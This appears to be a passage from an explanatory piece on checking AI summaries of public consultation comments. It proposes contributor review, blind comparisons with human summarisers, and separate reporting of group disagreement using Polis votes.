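Software could, at low cost, send each contributor their comment, its theme and the summary sentence that is supposed to cover it. Organisers shouldn't count a missing reply as approval, so they should publish how many people replied, how many objected and what changed as a result. A person should handle the objections, because a model that misrepresented a comment once may do so again.

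Weinberg also proposes that independent testers compare the tools with human summarisers. Any tool that preserved fewer dissenting and rare contributions than the humans did would be unfit for public use. The test would be easy to run, because a theme team and an AI summariser could work from the same thousand comments, and the commenters could rate both summaries without knowing which was which. It would also provide the human comparison that DeliberationBank lacks.

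Organisers can also report disagreement separately instead of leaving the summariser to mention it in passing. Polis makes this easy because it records how each group voted. In the town-centre example, the report would list Sunday closure as common ground and disabled parking as disputed, with 5% support in one group and 95% in the other. A proportional set of statements would also represent the smaller group if it were large enough.

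Written comments without votes, like those from California's state employees, are harder to report this way. A summariser can still state both positions and the reasons for them, but the organiser has to ask the participants to vote privately to find out how many hold each one.
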